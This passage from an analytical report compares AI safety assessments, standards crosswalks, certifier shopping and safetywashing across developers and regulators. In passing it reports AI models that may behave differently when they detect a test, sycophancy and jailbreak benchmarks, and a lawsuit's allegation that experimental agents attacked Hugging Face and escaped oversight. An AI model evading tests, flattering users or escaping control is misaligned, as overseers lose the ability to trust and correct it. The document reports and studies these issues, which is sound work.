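Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI turned down and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also send an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will see information withheld from the public.

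Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Conversations with staff matter because they can point assessors to problems they wouldn't have thought to look for in the records.

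OpenAI responded that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In September it proposed standards of its own, setting out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It is reasonable to give a company time to fix a security flaw before criminals learn about it, but here the company being assessed is drafting the rules.

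Broad access for an assessor doesn't guarantee that the public will see much of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up rival developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the redacted evidence. The assessor is probably better informed under Anthropic's arrangement than under OpenAI's, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

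The reasoning matters because an assessor can agree with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

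The closest thing to a common review of several companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR used one process to study the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. The pilot covered only one month and one kind of risk. But because the assessor and period were the same and the requests were similar, differences between the companies are more likely to be real.

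### What the AI Assurance Levels would reveal

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would make some of these differences easier to see. They recommend level 1 as the starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. If Anthropic had a level 2 audit and OpenAI a level 1 audit, a reader would know that Anthropic's auditors had relied less on what the company told them, but not whether Anthropic was safer.

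The levels combine depth and breadth, which don't always go together. Transluce's pilot will have fairly deep access, since Transluce will read raw chains of thought and examine at least one internal-only model, but it will study only one part of OpenAI's safety work. Any single level would therefore describe the pilot poorly.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit report to follow a standard structure that covers its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Readers could use the scope statement to tell Transluce's job from METR's. Auditors would examine four groups of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. If auditors covered all four at every company, readers could at least see which dangers a company's own framework left out.

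Under the proposal, auditors would still judge a company partly against its own safety policies, so two developers could both pass at level 2 with different limits for the same danger. ISSA 5000 has the same weakness in sustainability reporting. Auditors could also choose their own metrics, and one might allow ten attempts where another allowed fifty. This freedom helps auditors investigate something unexpected, but test scores from two audits at the same level may not be comparable.

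A direct description of evaluators' working conditions may be more useful in the short run. Transluce plans to document the terms of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If METR and Apollo did the same, readers could compare access and redaction terms item by item before anyone agrees on levels.

### Which claims readers can compare

Readers can compare the hacking ability of models that the same institute tested on the same range with similar limits. For example, they can conclude that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at attacking a weakly defended network. They can also compare successive models, such as Sol and Astra, on one developer's tests if the tests and settings stay the same, though the developer chose the tests. METR's four-company pilot supports some cautious comparisons of how companies handle misaligned agents.

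Readers can't yet compare claims that a model is "below threshold", because thresholds differ between companies and one company may have no threshold for a danger that another tracks. They also can't compare success rates from different testers unless the testers publish their settings. Claims that a model was "independently assessed" aren't comparable even when the assessor is the same. A claim that one developer is safer overall depends on how much weight each factor gets, which few developers state.

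AI testing has one advantage over ESG reporting, which is that a tester with access to the same version of a model can repeat a disputed test. Rating agencies that disagree about a company's labour practices cannot repeat the year they assessed. If testers published the model version, tools, safeguards, token limit and the result of every attempt at each task, a reader could often work out whether Tern had become more dangerous or had only been given forty more attempts.

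## What crosswalks between standards can and cannot do

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may have one customer who asks for alignment with the NIST framework and others in the EU, where the AI Act applies. The three instruments cover many of the same topics, so keeping separate policies and records for each would be wasteful. The usual remedy is a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one standard to those of another. The company can use it to see which of its records already meet the second standard and which gaps remain.

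### How a crosswalk is made

The first step is to split each standard into requirements small enough to check one at a time. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) did this for AI in transport systems, such as smart traffic signals. It took 55 requirements from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from the NIST framework, 154 in all. Even this step required choices. For example, the paper left out eight of the Act's requirements because only regulators or outside certifiers could carry them out.

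The next step is to match the requirements. For each pair, Butt and colleagues asked whether both requirements demand the same action on the same thing, whether one document would satisfy an assessor checking either, and whether every company that meets one would automatically meet the other. Rules on data quality and rules on bias both concern datasets but demand different actions, so the researchers kept them apart. They grouped the 154 requirements under 12 controls. Where one requirement was stricter than the others, they generally used it for the whole group.

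The last step is to label each match. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out five labels for cybersecurity and privacy standards. The invented examples below apply them to a requirement in standard A to "test the model's hacking ability before release".

| Label for A | Requirement in standard B |
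|---|---|
| Equal | Before release, measure by testing how well the model can hack |
| Broader | Test before release whether the model can write malware |
| Narrower | Test the model's hacking ability before release and every three months afterwards |
| Partial overlap | Test before release whether the model can write malware or help make weapons |
| No match | Publish the energy used in training |

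A company that meets A also meets B in the first two rows, but not in the others. The labels can depend on whether the mapper compares wording or meaning. Scarfone and colleagues describe two nearly identical rules on access credentials, one for "users" and one for "individuals". The wording differs slightly, but the rules mean the same thing if both words cover the same people.

Many crosswalks have no labels, as Scarfone and colleagues point out. The reader then learns only that two requirements are related, and has to open both documents to find out how.

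Labelling takes judgement, which makes it hard to automate. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) used five language models to compare a British research agenda with nine other policy documents. The models scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5 under fifteen headings, and the scores depended heavily on the model. Three human experts scored two of the pairs and largely agreed with each other, but the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. The experts worked from summaries written by a model, so they might have agreed less if they had started from the documents. All five models were open-weight, and the best current models might do better.

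### One match across three instruments

NIST hosts a crosswalk from its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, which Microsoft supplied. One row deals with switching a system off. The NIST outcome, Manage 2.4, calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use. The crosswalk matches it to four ISO entries:

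- "Intended use of the AI system"
- "System documentation and information for users"
- "AI system technical documentation"
- "Processes for responsible design and development of AI systems"

None of these headings mentions shutting a system down. Larkfield could write down what Tern is for, document how it works and follow a careful design process, yet have nobody with the authority or the technical means to shut it down. The guidance under a heading can cover more than the heading does, but the crosswalk doesn't label matches as full or partial, so a reader can't tell which Microsoft considered this one to be.

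Article 14 of the AI Act is closer to the NIST outcome, because it requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, while the NIST outcome applies to any AI system that departs from its intended use. A company might also satisfy the NIST outcome by replacing the system over several weeks, whereas Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to halt it immediately. A crosswalk that recorded all three texts as "human override" would lose these differences.

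Butt and colleagues match the same NIST outcome to Article 14 and to ISO controls A.15.3 and A.15.4. The controls in ISO/IEC 42001 run only from A.2 to A.10, so these references appear to be wrong. Their software confirmed that each of the 154 requirements linked to one of the 12 controls, but a check for broken links can't detect a wrong clause number in the catalogue. They plan to have more than one person code a sample of the requirements, which might catch such errors.

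Being listed on NIST's website does not guarantee a crosswalk's quality either. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, users submitted the listed crosswalks, and NIST neither endorses the other standard nor implies that the match is complete. NIST staff check that a submission represents NIST's own framework accurately, but the listing rules do not require the same check for the other document. Crosswalks also go out of date. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk uses the final draft of that standard, and a revised version has already replaced an older crosswalk to a different ISO standard on AI risk.

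### Chains of crosswalks

NIST also lists crosswalks between its framework and Singapore's AI Verify, as well as guidelines from Japan and South Korea, so the framework can serve as a hub. Linking ten standards directly to one another would take 45 crosswalks, while linking them all through one of the ten would take nine. A company that had used AI Verify could look up the matching NIST outcomes and then the ISO entries that match those.

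Matches can be lost when crosswalks are chained. Suppose standards A, B and C have 100 requirements each. Eighty of A's requirements match one-to-one with requirements in B, and eighty of B's match one-to-one with requirements in C. B then has 20 requirements with no match in A and 20 with no match in C. If these two sets don't overlap, only 60 of A's requirements can be traced through B to C. If they are the same 20, all 80 can, and if the unmatched requirements are distributed at random, about 64 can. Adding a third crosswalk of the same quality lowers the worst case to 40.

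This calculation assumes that matched requirements are equal. If they only partly overlap, the two ends of the chain may have nothing in common. Suppose A requires testing and logs, B requires logs and incident reports, and C requires incident reports and staff training. A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, but A and C share nothing. "Broader" matches are more reliable, because if A is broader than B and B is broader than C, A must be broader than C. A company can therefore rely on a chain only if the crosswalks label the type of each match, and the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk on NIST's list does not.

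### A single taxonomy for three instruments

Mapping every instrument to a new, neutral structure is one way to avoid chains. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) does this for ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act. Its taxonomy sorts their requirements into eight subjects, such as data, human oversight and suppliers, and compares the instruments on five "layers": their purpose, what they govern, their concept of risk, the controls they require and the evidence they produce. A company would keep one library of controls and evidence, with each item traced to the clauses it addresses.

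Dhiman's taxonomy has layers because Dhiman thinks ordinary crosswalks hide differences that no table can remove. Only the Act is law, and it governs particular AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 governs the organisation. The instruments also define risk differently. A bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk under the Act because it appears on a list, even if the bank's own tests find little remaining risk. The taxonomy records the legal classification and the test result separately instead of averaging them, so that a good result doesn't obscure a legal duty.

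Dhiman also makes clear that the taxonomy cannot turn an ISO certificate into proof of compliance with the Act. The taxonomy is also untested in real companies. Butt and colleagues give the best available estimate of reduced paperwork, calculating that their 12 controls would cut the number of documents by about 46 per cent in deployments that span vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud. They used modelled cases and counted documents rather than hours of work. The benefit would probably be smaller for frontier models, because Dhiman finds that all three instruments only partly address general-purpose AI and agents.

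### Mappings among ESG standards

ESG standard setters made crosswalks both before and after their standards consolidated. In 2019 CDP, the CDSB, GRI, the IIRC and SASB compared their climate disclosures with the TCFD's recommendations. In 2024 the IFRS Foundation and EFRAG, the body that drafts the EU's standards, published guidance for companies that report under both the ISSB's and the EU's standards. The guidance matched the climate disclosures in the two sets of standards and explained what a company using one set had to add to comply with the other. EFRAG and GRI also mapped their standards and agreed that a company reporting under the EU's standards could count as reporting "with reference to" GRI's, a weaker claim than full compliance.

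With these mappings, a multinational can collect its emissions figures once and use them in several reports. The total savings are uncertain because companies had little time to use the 2024 guidance before the EU exempted most of them and rewrote its standards, making parts of the guidance outdated. A mapping saves nothing where only one standard requires the information. Brackwater, the invented drinks company, would still have to investigate the farmers' losses for an EU report even if its ISSB report could leave them out.

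It is hard to know whether the mappings delayed consolidation or prepared for it, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. They probably helped consolidate the investor-focused standards. The 2019 comparison identified the overlaps a year before the five bodies published their joint plan, and the ISSB later built its climate standard from the same material. GRI took part in the same work but stayed independent because it wrote for a different audience, which mapping could not change. Mapping seems to have made it easier for GRI to coexist with the ISSB, since companies could use both sets of standards with less duplication.

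### Same definition, different measurements

Two standards can have identical wording and still produce different results. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened with nanomaterials. In 2011 the European Commission recommended a single definition of a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. But laboratories used different measuring techniques, and some laboratories classified identical materials differently.

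The EU-funded project NanoDefine, with 29 partners in 11 countries, set out to fix this. It evaluated more than 40 measuring methods, compared results between laboratories and wrote 23 detailed procedures for preparing samples, measuring particles and analysing the data. It also produced software to help users choose a suitable method. Faveri and colleagues report that the project showed several techniques could give consistent results if laboratories followed the procedures. They also report that the Commission cited the project's work when it revised the definition in 2022.

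AI evaluation has a similar problem. A crosswalk would label two safety policies equivalent if both used Larkfield's limit of twelve hacking tasks, yet Tern could pass under one tester and fail under another who allowed more attempts. Fixing this may be harder than it was for nanomaterials, because measuring a particle doesn't change its size, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

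### Mutual recognition and the Common Criteria

A crosswalk matches the text of one standard to that of another, whereas mutual recognition means that one body accepts another's certificates or test results as its own. To do that, the accepting body has to trust the assessors as well as the standard they used.

Governments have decades of experience recognizing each other's certificates in IT security. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls and smartcards. A licensed laboratory tests the product, a national body issues the certificate, and the other countries in the recognition arrangement accept it, so the vendor doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in each one. The arrangement had 36 participants in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. At the last count given there, in March 2023, 18 national schemes were issuing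 certificates. The other participants only accept them.

Each evaluation has an assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product is necessarily more secure. Under the 2000 arrangement, participants recognised results up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. If a German laboratory evaluates a chip at level 5, the other participants need to recognise the result only up to level 2.

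There is an exception for products that a laboratory evaluates against a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of security requirements that experts from several countries write together for one type of product. Governments therefore accept more of each other's results where they have agreed more precisely on what to test. The general limit is probably low because a deeper evaluation depends more on the laboratory's judgement, which a foreign government can't easily check. Under the earlier arrangement, Common Criteria participants could also refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with national law, for instance if the product was meant to protect classified information.

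Recognition can also reduce a country's incentive to do its own evaluations. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because it thought product evaluation was becoming less relevant and saw little demand from vendors, but it still accepts other countries' certificates. This saves Britain money, but it works only while enough other countries keep paying for evaluations.

A new regional scheme can also make recognition less certain. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* describes the EU's own certification scheme, which is based on the Common Criteria. While the EU was drafting it, Eurosmart (2023), an industry association, warned that recognition outside the EU remained uncertain. It wanted member states to uphold the existing arrangement until the EU had an equivalent one. France and Germany have meanwhile agreed to recognise each other's quicker, fixed-time evaluations. Their agreement,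 published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, commits them to work towards "a consistent and comparable level of assurance" and to discuss their methods openly.

Governments would probably find it easiest to start by accepting foreign AI test results that depend little on the tester's judgement, such as scores on a fixed public benchmark. A government might reasonably want to repeat a foreign test of whether a model can attack its own power grid. AI certificates would also have to expire much sooner than Common Criteria certificates, which normally stay on the arrangement's current list for five years. An update made Tern's capability test obsolete in six weeks.

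### Whether crosswalks make convergence unnecessary

Dhiman sees AI governance as converging through interaction rather than consolidation, and values a taxonomy mainly for making the differences clear and the common parts reusable. On this view, there is little need to merge the standards, because a company could satisfy several instruments from one library of evidence and each government could keep the rules it wanted. This is a good argument that crosswalks can reduce the cost of compliance, but they help the people who read safety claims much less. A buyer comparing one supplier's audited certificate with another's unaudited declaration doesn't see the evidence behind either, and even a perfect crosswalk between the two standards wouldn't show whether the declaration was true.

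The opposite worry is that crosswalks could help keep standards separate. Companies pay for most of the duplication, and their complaints helped push the ESG standard setters together. If a crosswalk removed most of that cost, companies would have less reason to complain, and each standard setter could more easily keep its own standard. HITRUST, which sells a certification for AI security, has mapped its requirements to ISO/IEC 42001 and warns that they "support but may not fully cover" what ISO expects. The mapping is useful to a company that wants both certificates, and also gives it a reason to buy both.

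Crosswalks are still worth making, although the worry is plausible. Scarfone and colleagues note that mapping exposes ambiguous wording and duplicated requirements, which drafters can correct in the next version. The ESG bodies used such comparisons as they worked toward a merger. The case against relying on crosswalks alone is stronger, and much of it comes from the Common Criteria. The participating governments all used the same standard, so they needed no crosswalk, yet they lowered the highest level of assurance they would generally accept from one another. They made an exception only where their experts had agreed in detail on the requirements for a particular type of product. A hacking test for frontier models would need similarly detailed agreement, including on the number of attempts.

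## Greenwashing, safetywashing and the choice of a lenient certifier

If three agencies rate a company differently, the company can advertise the highest rating and leave out the other two. Nothing in the advertisement would be false, but readers would get too favourable a picture. A common argument for merging standards is that multiple schemes make it easy to mislead readers this way.

*Greenwashing* means presenting a company or product as greener than the evidence supports, and *safetywashing* means presenting one as safer. Neither requires a false statement or an intention to deceive. It would be safetywashing for Larkfield, the invented developer, to advertise its model Tern as "independently assessed for safety" on the basis of the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the certifier never ran Tern.

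An honest error is a statement that the company had good grounds for at the time and corrects once it learns the statement is wrong. *Puffery* is praise too vague to check, such as "we care deeply about safety". Puffery is usually legal, but it can be hard to distinguish from a factual claim.

### The DWS case

DWS, Deutsche Bank's asset management arm, paid penalties in two countries for greenwashing. The SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) describes the American case. DWS's US subsidiary had told clients that it followed specific policies for considering ESG factors in its research and recommendations, but the SEC found that it did not adequately carry out parts of its policy from August 2018 until late 2021. The firm paid $19 million without admitting or denying the findings. The other $6 million of the $25 million total was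 for a separate failure over money-laundering controls.

Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS another €25 million in April 2025 over its claims to be a "leader" in ESG and to have ESG in its "DNA", according to AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025). The prosecutors compared these claims with what the firm did and concluded that they did not match reality, even though both sound like puffery. DWS accepted the fine and described its past marketing as "sometimes exuberant". ESG Dive reports that the fine was for "negligent infringement", so it did not depend on an intention to deceive.

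Merging the ESG standards would probably not have prevented the DWS case, because the firm fell short of a policy it had written itself and outsiders could not see the gap. According to Private Banker International, the investigation began after a whistleblower came forward.

### Whether companies can choose their assessor

Fragmentation leads to misleading claims if companies can choose among schemes, they choose the one that makes them look best, and readers do not take that choice into account. The argument fails if any of these conditions is false.

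*Certifier shopping* means choosing the scheme or assessor expected to give the most favourable result. How much choice a company has depends largely on who hires the assessor. A company that wants a credit rating usually pays for it and can decide which agencies to approach. ESG agencies mostly work for investors, so a company can choose which rating to advertise but can't stop other agencies from rating it.

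AI developers can choose some of their assessors but not others. The Future of Life Institute grades them whether or not they agree to it. But they decide which outside testers get early access and which benchmarks to include in a launch announcement. A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can choose the certifier and which part of its business the certificate will cover.

Merging standards would remove only some of these choices. Even if every country adopted the same hacking test, Larkfield could hire a tester who allowed fewer attempts at each task, unless the standard set the number.

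### How much a company gains from its best rating

The gain from choosing the best of several ratings depends on how much they disagree. Suppose each rating equals the company's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, and each agency's ratings have a variance of 1. Berg and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.54 between ESG agencies' ratings. If any two agencies' ratings correlate at that level, true quality accounts for 0.54 of the variance and error for the other 0.46, so the error has a standard deviation of √0.46, or about 0.68.

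The largest of three independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 0.846 on average. The best of three ratings therefore overrates a company by an average of 0.846 × 0.678, or about 0.57 standard deviations. For the best of five, the figure is 1.163 × 0.678, or about 0.79.

The last column of the table shows the chance that a company of exactly average true quality would have its best rating fall in the top tenth of all individual ratings.

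| Ratings to choose from | Average gain, in standard deviations | Chance that an average company appears to be in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 14% |

The gain would be different if the errors were not random. Some ESG agencies consistently favour certain companies, and a company that knows which agency favours it can go straight there. Nobody has a reliable figure for how closely AI assessors agree, so the table only shows how shopping works, and its figures are not estimates for AI.

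Shopping for ratings also distorts comparisons less if every company does it equally. If each published the best of three ratings, their scores would rise by about the same amount on average, and their order would change little. Comparisons are distorted most when one company chooses from five ratings and its rival has only one. In both cases, more companies will reach a buyer's fixed pass mark than should.

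### Whether readers allow for the choice

A reader who knew that every company had picked the best of three ratings could subtract 0.57 from each published rating. But readers usually don't know how many ratings a company obtained. If they subtracted 0.57 from every rating, a company that had obtained and published only one would look worse than it was, and would have a reason to shop around next time.

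The standard economic model of this problem is more optimistic about readers. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole consider a company that needs a certifier to persuade users of its product's worth. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the company relative to the users. The company picks one, which studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes such as a lower price. Users then decide whether to buy. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but users trust its endorsement more.

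A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose nobody knows how safe a product is, and every safety score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Customers know how strict each certifier is, and will buy only if they expect a score of at least 70. A certifier with a pass mark of 40 would endorse the product 60 per cent of the time, and customers would expect an endorsed product to score 70, which is just enough for them to buy. A certifier with a pass mark of 20 would endorse it 80 per cent of the time, but customers would then expect a score of only 60 and would not buy. The company therefore does better with the stricter certifier.

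Suppose a stronger company's product is so useful that its customers will accept an expected score of 60. That company can use the lenient certifier and pass 80 per cent of the time. A weaker company whose customers insist on 80 needs a certifier with a pass mark of 60, and has only a 40 per cent chance of passing. Contrary to what critics of certifier shopping usually expect, the model therefore predicts that strong companies will use lenient certifiers and make few concessions, while weak companies will need strict ones.

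Some evidence for this prediction comes from the bodies that set technical standards. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found that bodies friendlier to a technology's sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, and that better standards tended to go to friendlier bodies. Choosing a lenient certifier is therefore not necessarily a sign of a bad product. However, companies that adopt technical standards often have engineers who can judge the standards and the bodies behind them, while most buyers of AI products do not.

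The reassuring result depends on customers knowing how strict each certifier is. If customers in the example believed that the lenient certifier's pass mark was 40, they would expect an average score of 70 and buy the product, but the actual average would be 60. That mistake is easy to make in AI assurance, where many assessors are new, AIUC-1 changes every quarter, and developers often keep the terms of access private. Lerner and Tirole also find that regulation cannot improve on private choices in some cases and can reduce welfare in others. Those results are a weak argument against regulating AI certifiers whose strictness buyers can't judge.

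### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

A developer can also choose a flattering test instead of a lenient assessor. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines this possibility and uses the term in a narrower sense, to mean presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They combined these into a single capability score, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models (about 71 per cent of it). They reversed the scores on some safety benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking.

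| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
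| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer that trained a larger model and did no extra safety work could therefore expect a better ETHICS score and advertise it as progress on safety. The same model would probably also be more sycophantic and better at answering questions about weapons.

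Even two measures of the same quality can differ in this way. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, because the score also improves when a model gets more answers right. Another measure, which counts only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20. A developer that wanted to show better calibration without working on it would choose the Brier score.

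An improvement can still be valuable when the correlation is high. People are better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, even if it improved only because it was larger. But a developer misleads people if it cites the improvement to imply that it made a special effort on safety, or that the model is safer overall.

Instructions from a benchmark's creators may not prevent misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers, which its creators presented as a point of comparison for the ambiguous questions that test for bias. Scores on the clear questions correlated with capability at 0.77. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported these scores as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues wanted new benchmarks to come with their capability correlations, and preferred designs that remove the effect of capability.

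The models in the study are now more than two years old, so the exact correlations may no longer hold. OpenAI's tests of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol showed that behaviour does not always get worse as models improve. Some newer benchmarks test behaviour more directly. For example, the Center for AI Safety's test of honesty under pressure is harder than TruthfulQA to pass on general knowledge alone.

### False claims about AI in court

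Greenwashing cases in the US usually rely on either consumer protection law, which covers misleading marketing, or securities law, which covers claims that mislead investors (Czarnezki, Martin and Ballan, 2025, *AI & ESG*). Authorities have used both against AI companies.

The securities cases have mostly concerned whether the AI existed or worked. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI, according to Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024). Neither admitted nor denied the charges. Delphia had said that it used AI to help choose investments, but PLANADVISER reports that it never applied AI to the data it began collecting for this purpose in 2019. SEC examiners raised the problem in 2021 and Delphia did not adequately correct its statements until 2023,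 so the claim was hard to defend as an honest error after 2021, even if it began as one.

Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes two cases with higher stakes. The former head of Kubient, an advertising technology firm, went to prison for a year and a day after pleading guilty in a case over its AI fraud detector. The SEC alleged that he had fabricated results for the product. Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors allege that contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand and that the true automation rate was "effectively zero". He has pleaded not guilty. Private investors filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023.

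None of these enforcement cases required deciding whether an AI system was safe. Investigators could establish that Delphia never used AI on its data, but there is no agreed test for whether safeguards are adequate. A developer that exaggerates how safe its AI system is would therefore probably be harder to prosecute than one that claims to have a product that doesn't exist.

Two American states are now trying. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and deceiving the public about ChatGPT's dangers. California followed in November, after OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,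 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. These allegations are unproven, and OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

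### OpenAI and its two frameworks

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking this law several times, and OpenAI says it is confident it complies.

The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February and rated "High" for cyber risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the Midas Project's claim that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. The company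 conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such independence. A company that writes its own criteria can therefore end up interpreting them after the fact.

The later dispute involved two sets of criteria. In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations. In it, OpenAI says it will assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for hacking, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for its major releases by mid-September. It had instead reported on GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its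 practices meet specific regulations.

This looks like certifier shopping within a single company, but the motive is unclear, since OpenAI still gave Astra its most serious rating for hacking under the Preparedness Framework. The more important problem is that readers got no rating for loss of control, a danger that OpenAI had promised to rate. The Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for it.

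### When a single weak standard is worse

Merging the schemes into one weak standard could make misleading claims more persuasive, because an official seal makes a weak result look authoritative. There may also be no second opinion. When there are several schemes, a sceptical buyer can ask why a company chose a particular one, and a strict assessor can expose a lenient one.

In the earlier calculation, a single standard that overrated every company by one standard deviation would inflate their ratings more than letting each company choose the best of five. It would leave their order unchanged, so a buyer could still tell which of two models was safer. But it would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether either model was safe enough to release, which is usually the more important question for catastrophic risks.

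Economic theory supports part of this worry. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) shows that in a simple setting a standards body can certify effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. Companies seeking approval may find such a body unattractive. If developers dominate the drafting of a common AI standard, users would have good reason to discount it, but a law or a procurement rule could make them accept it anyway.

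Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53, California's AI safety law, sets a low floor, under which a developer can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A developer with an undemanding plan could truthfully say that it complied with the law, and many readers would think this meant more than it does. But the law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a developer that breaks its own plan risks a fine as well as embarrassment. A weak standard can still reduce misleading claims if it makes companies state specific commitments and someone enforces them.

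Requiring developers to publish every assessment they commission might help more than merging the schemes. Under the same assumptions, the error in an average of three ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.39, compared with 0.68 for a single rating. The disagreement between assessors that makes shopping profitable would then give readers better information. The rule would have to cover assessments that were stopped early, or developers could cancel unfavourable ones before they were finished. It would do little about developers that hired only assessors they already knew to be lenient.

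## Whether a single standard would make AI safer

Even if a single standard stopped developers from choosing tests that make their systems look safe, it might not make AI safer. The argument that it would has three premises: a single standard makes safety claims comparable; comparable claims let buyers, investors and regulators reward safer developers; and those rewards change what developers do.

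*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) applies the argument to insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. In the paper's model, a buyer values an AI system at *E* − *λσ*, where *E* is the expected financial return, *σ* is its standard deviation, and *λ* measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty.

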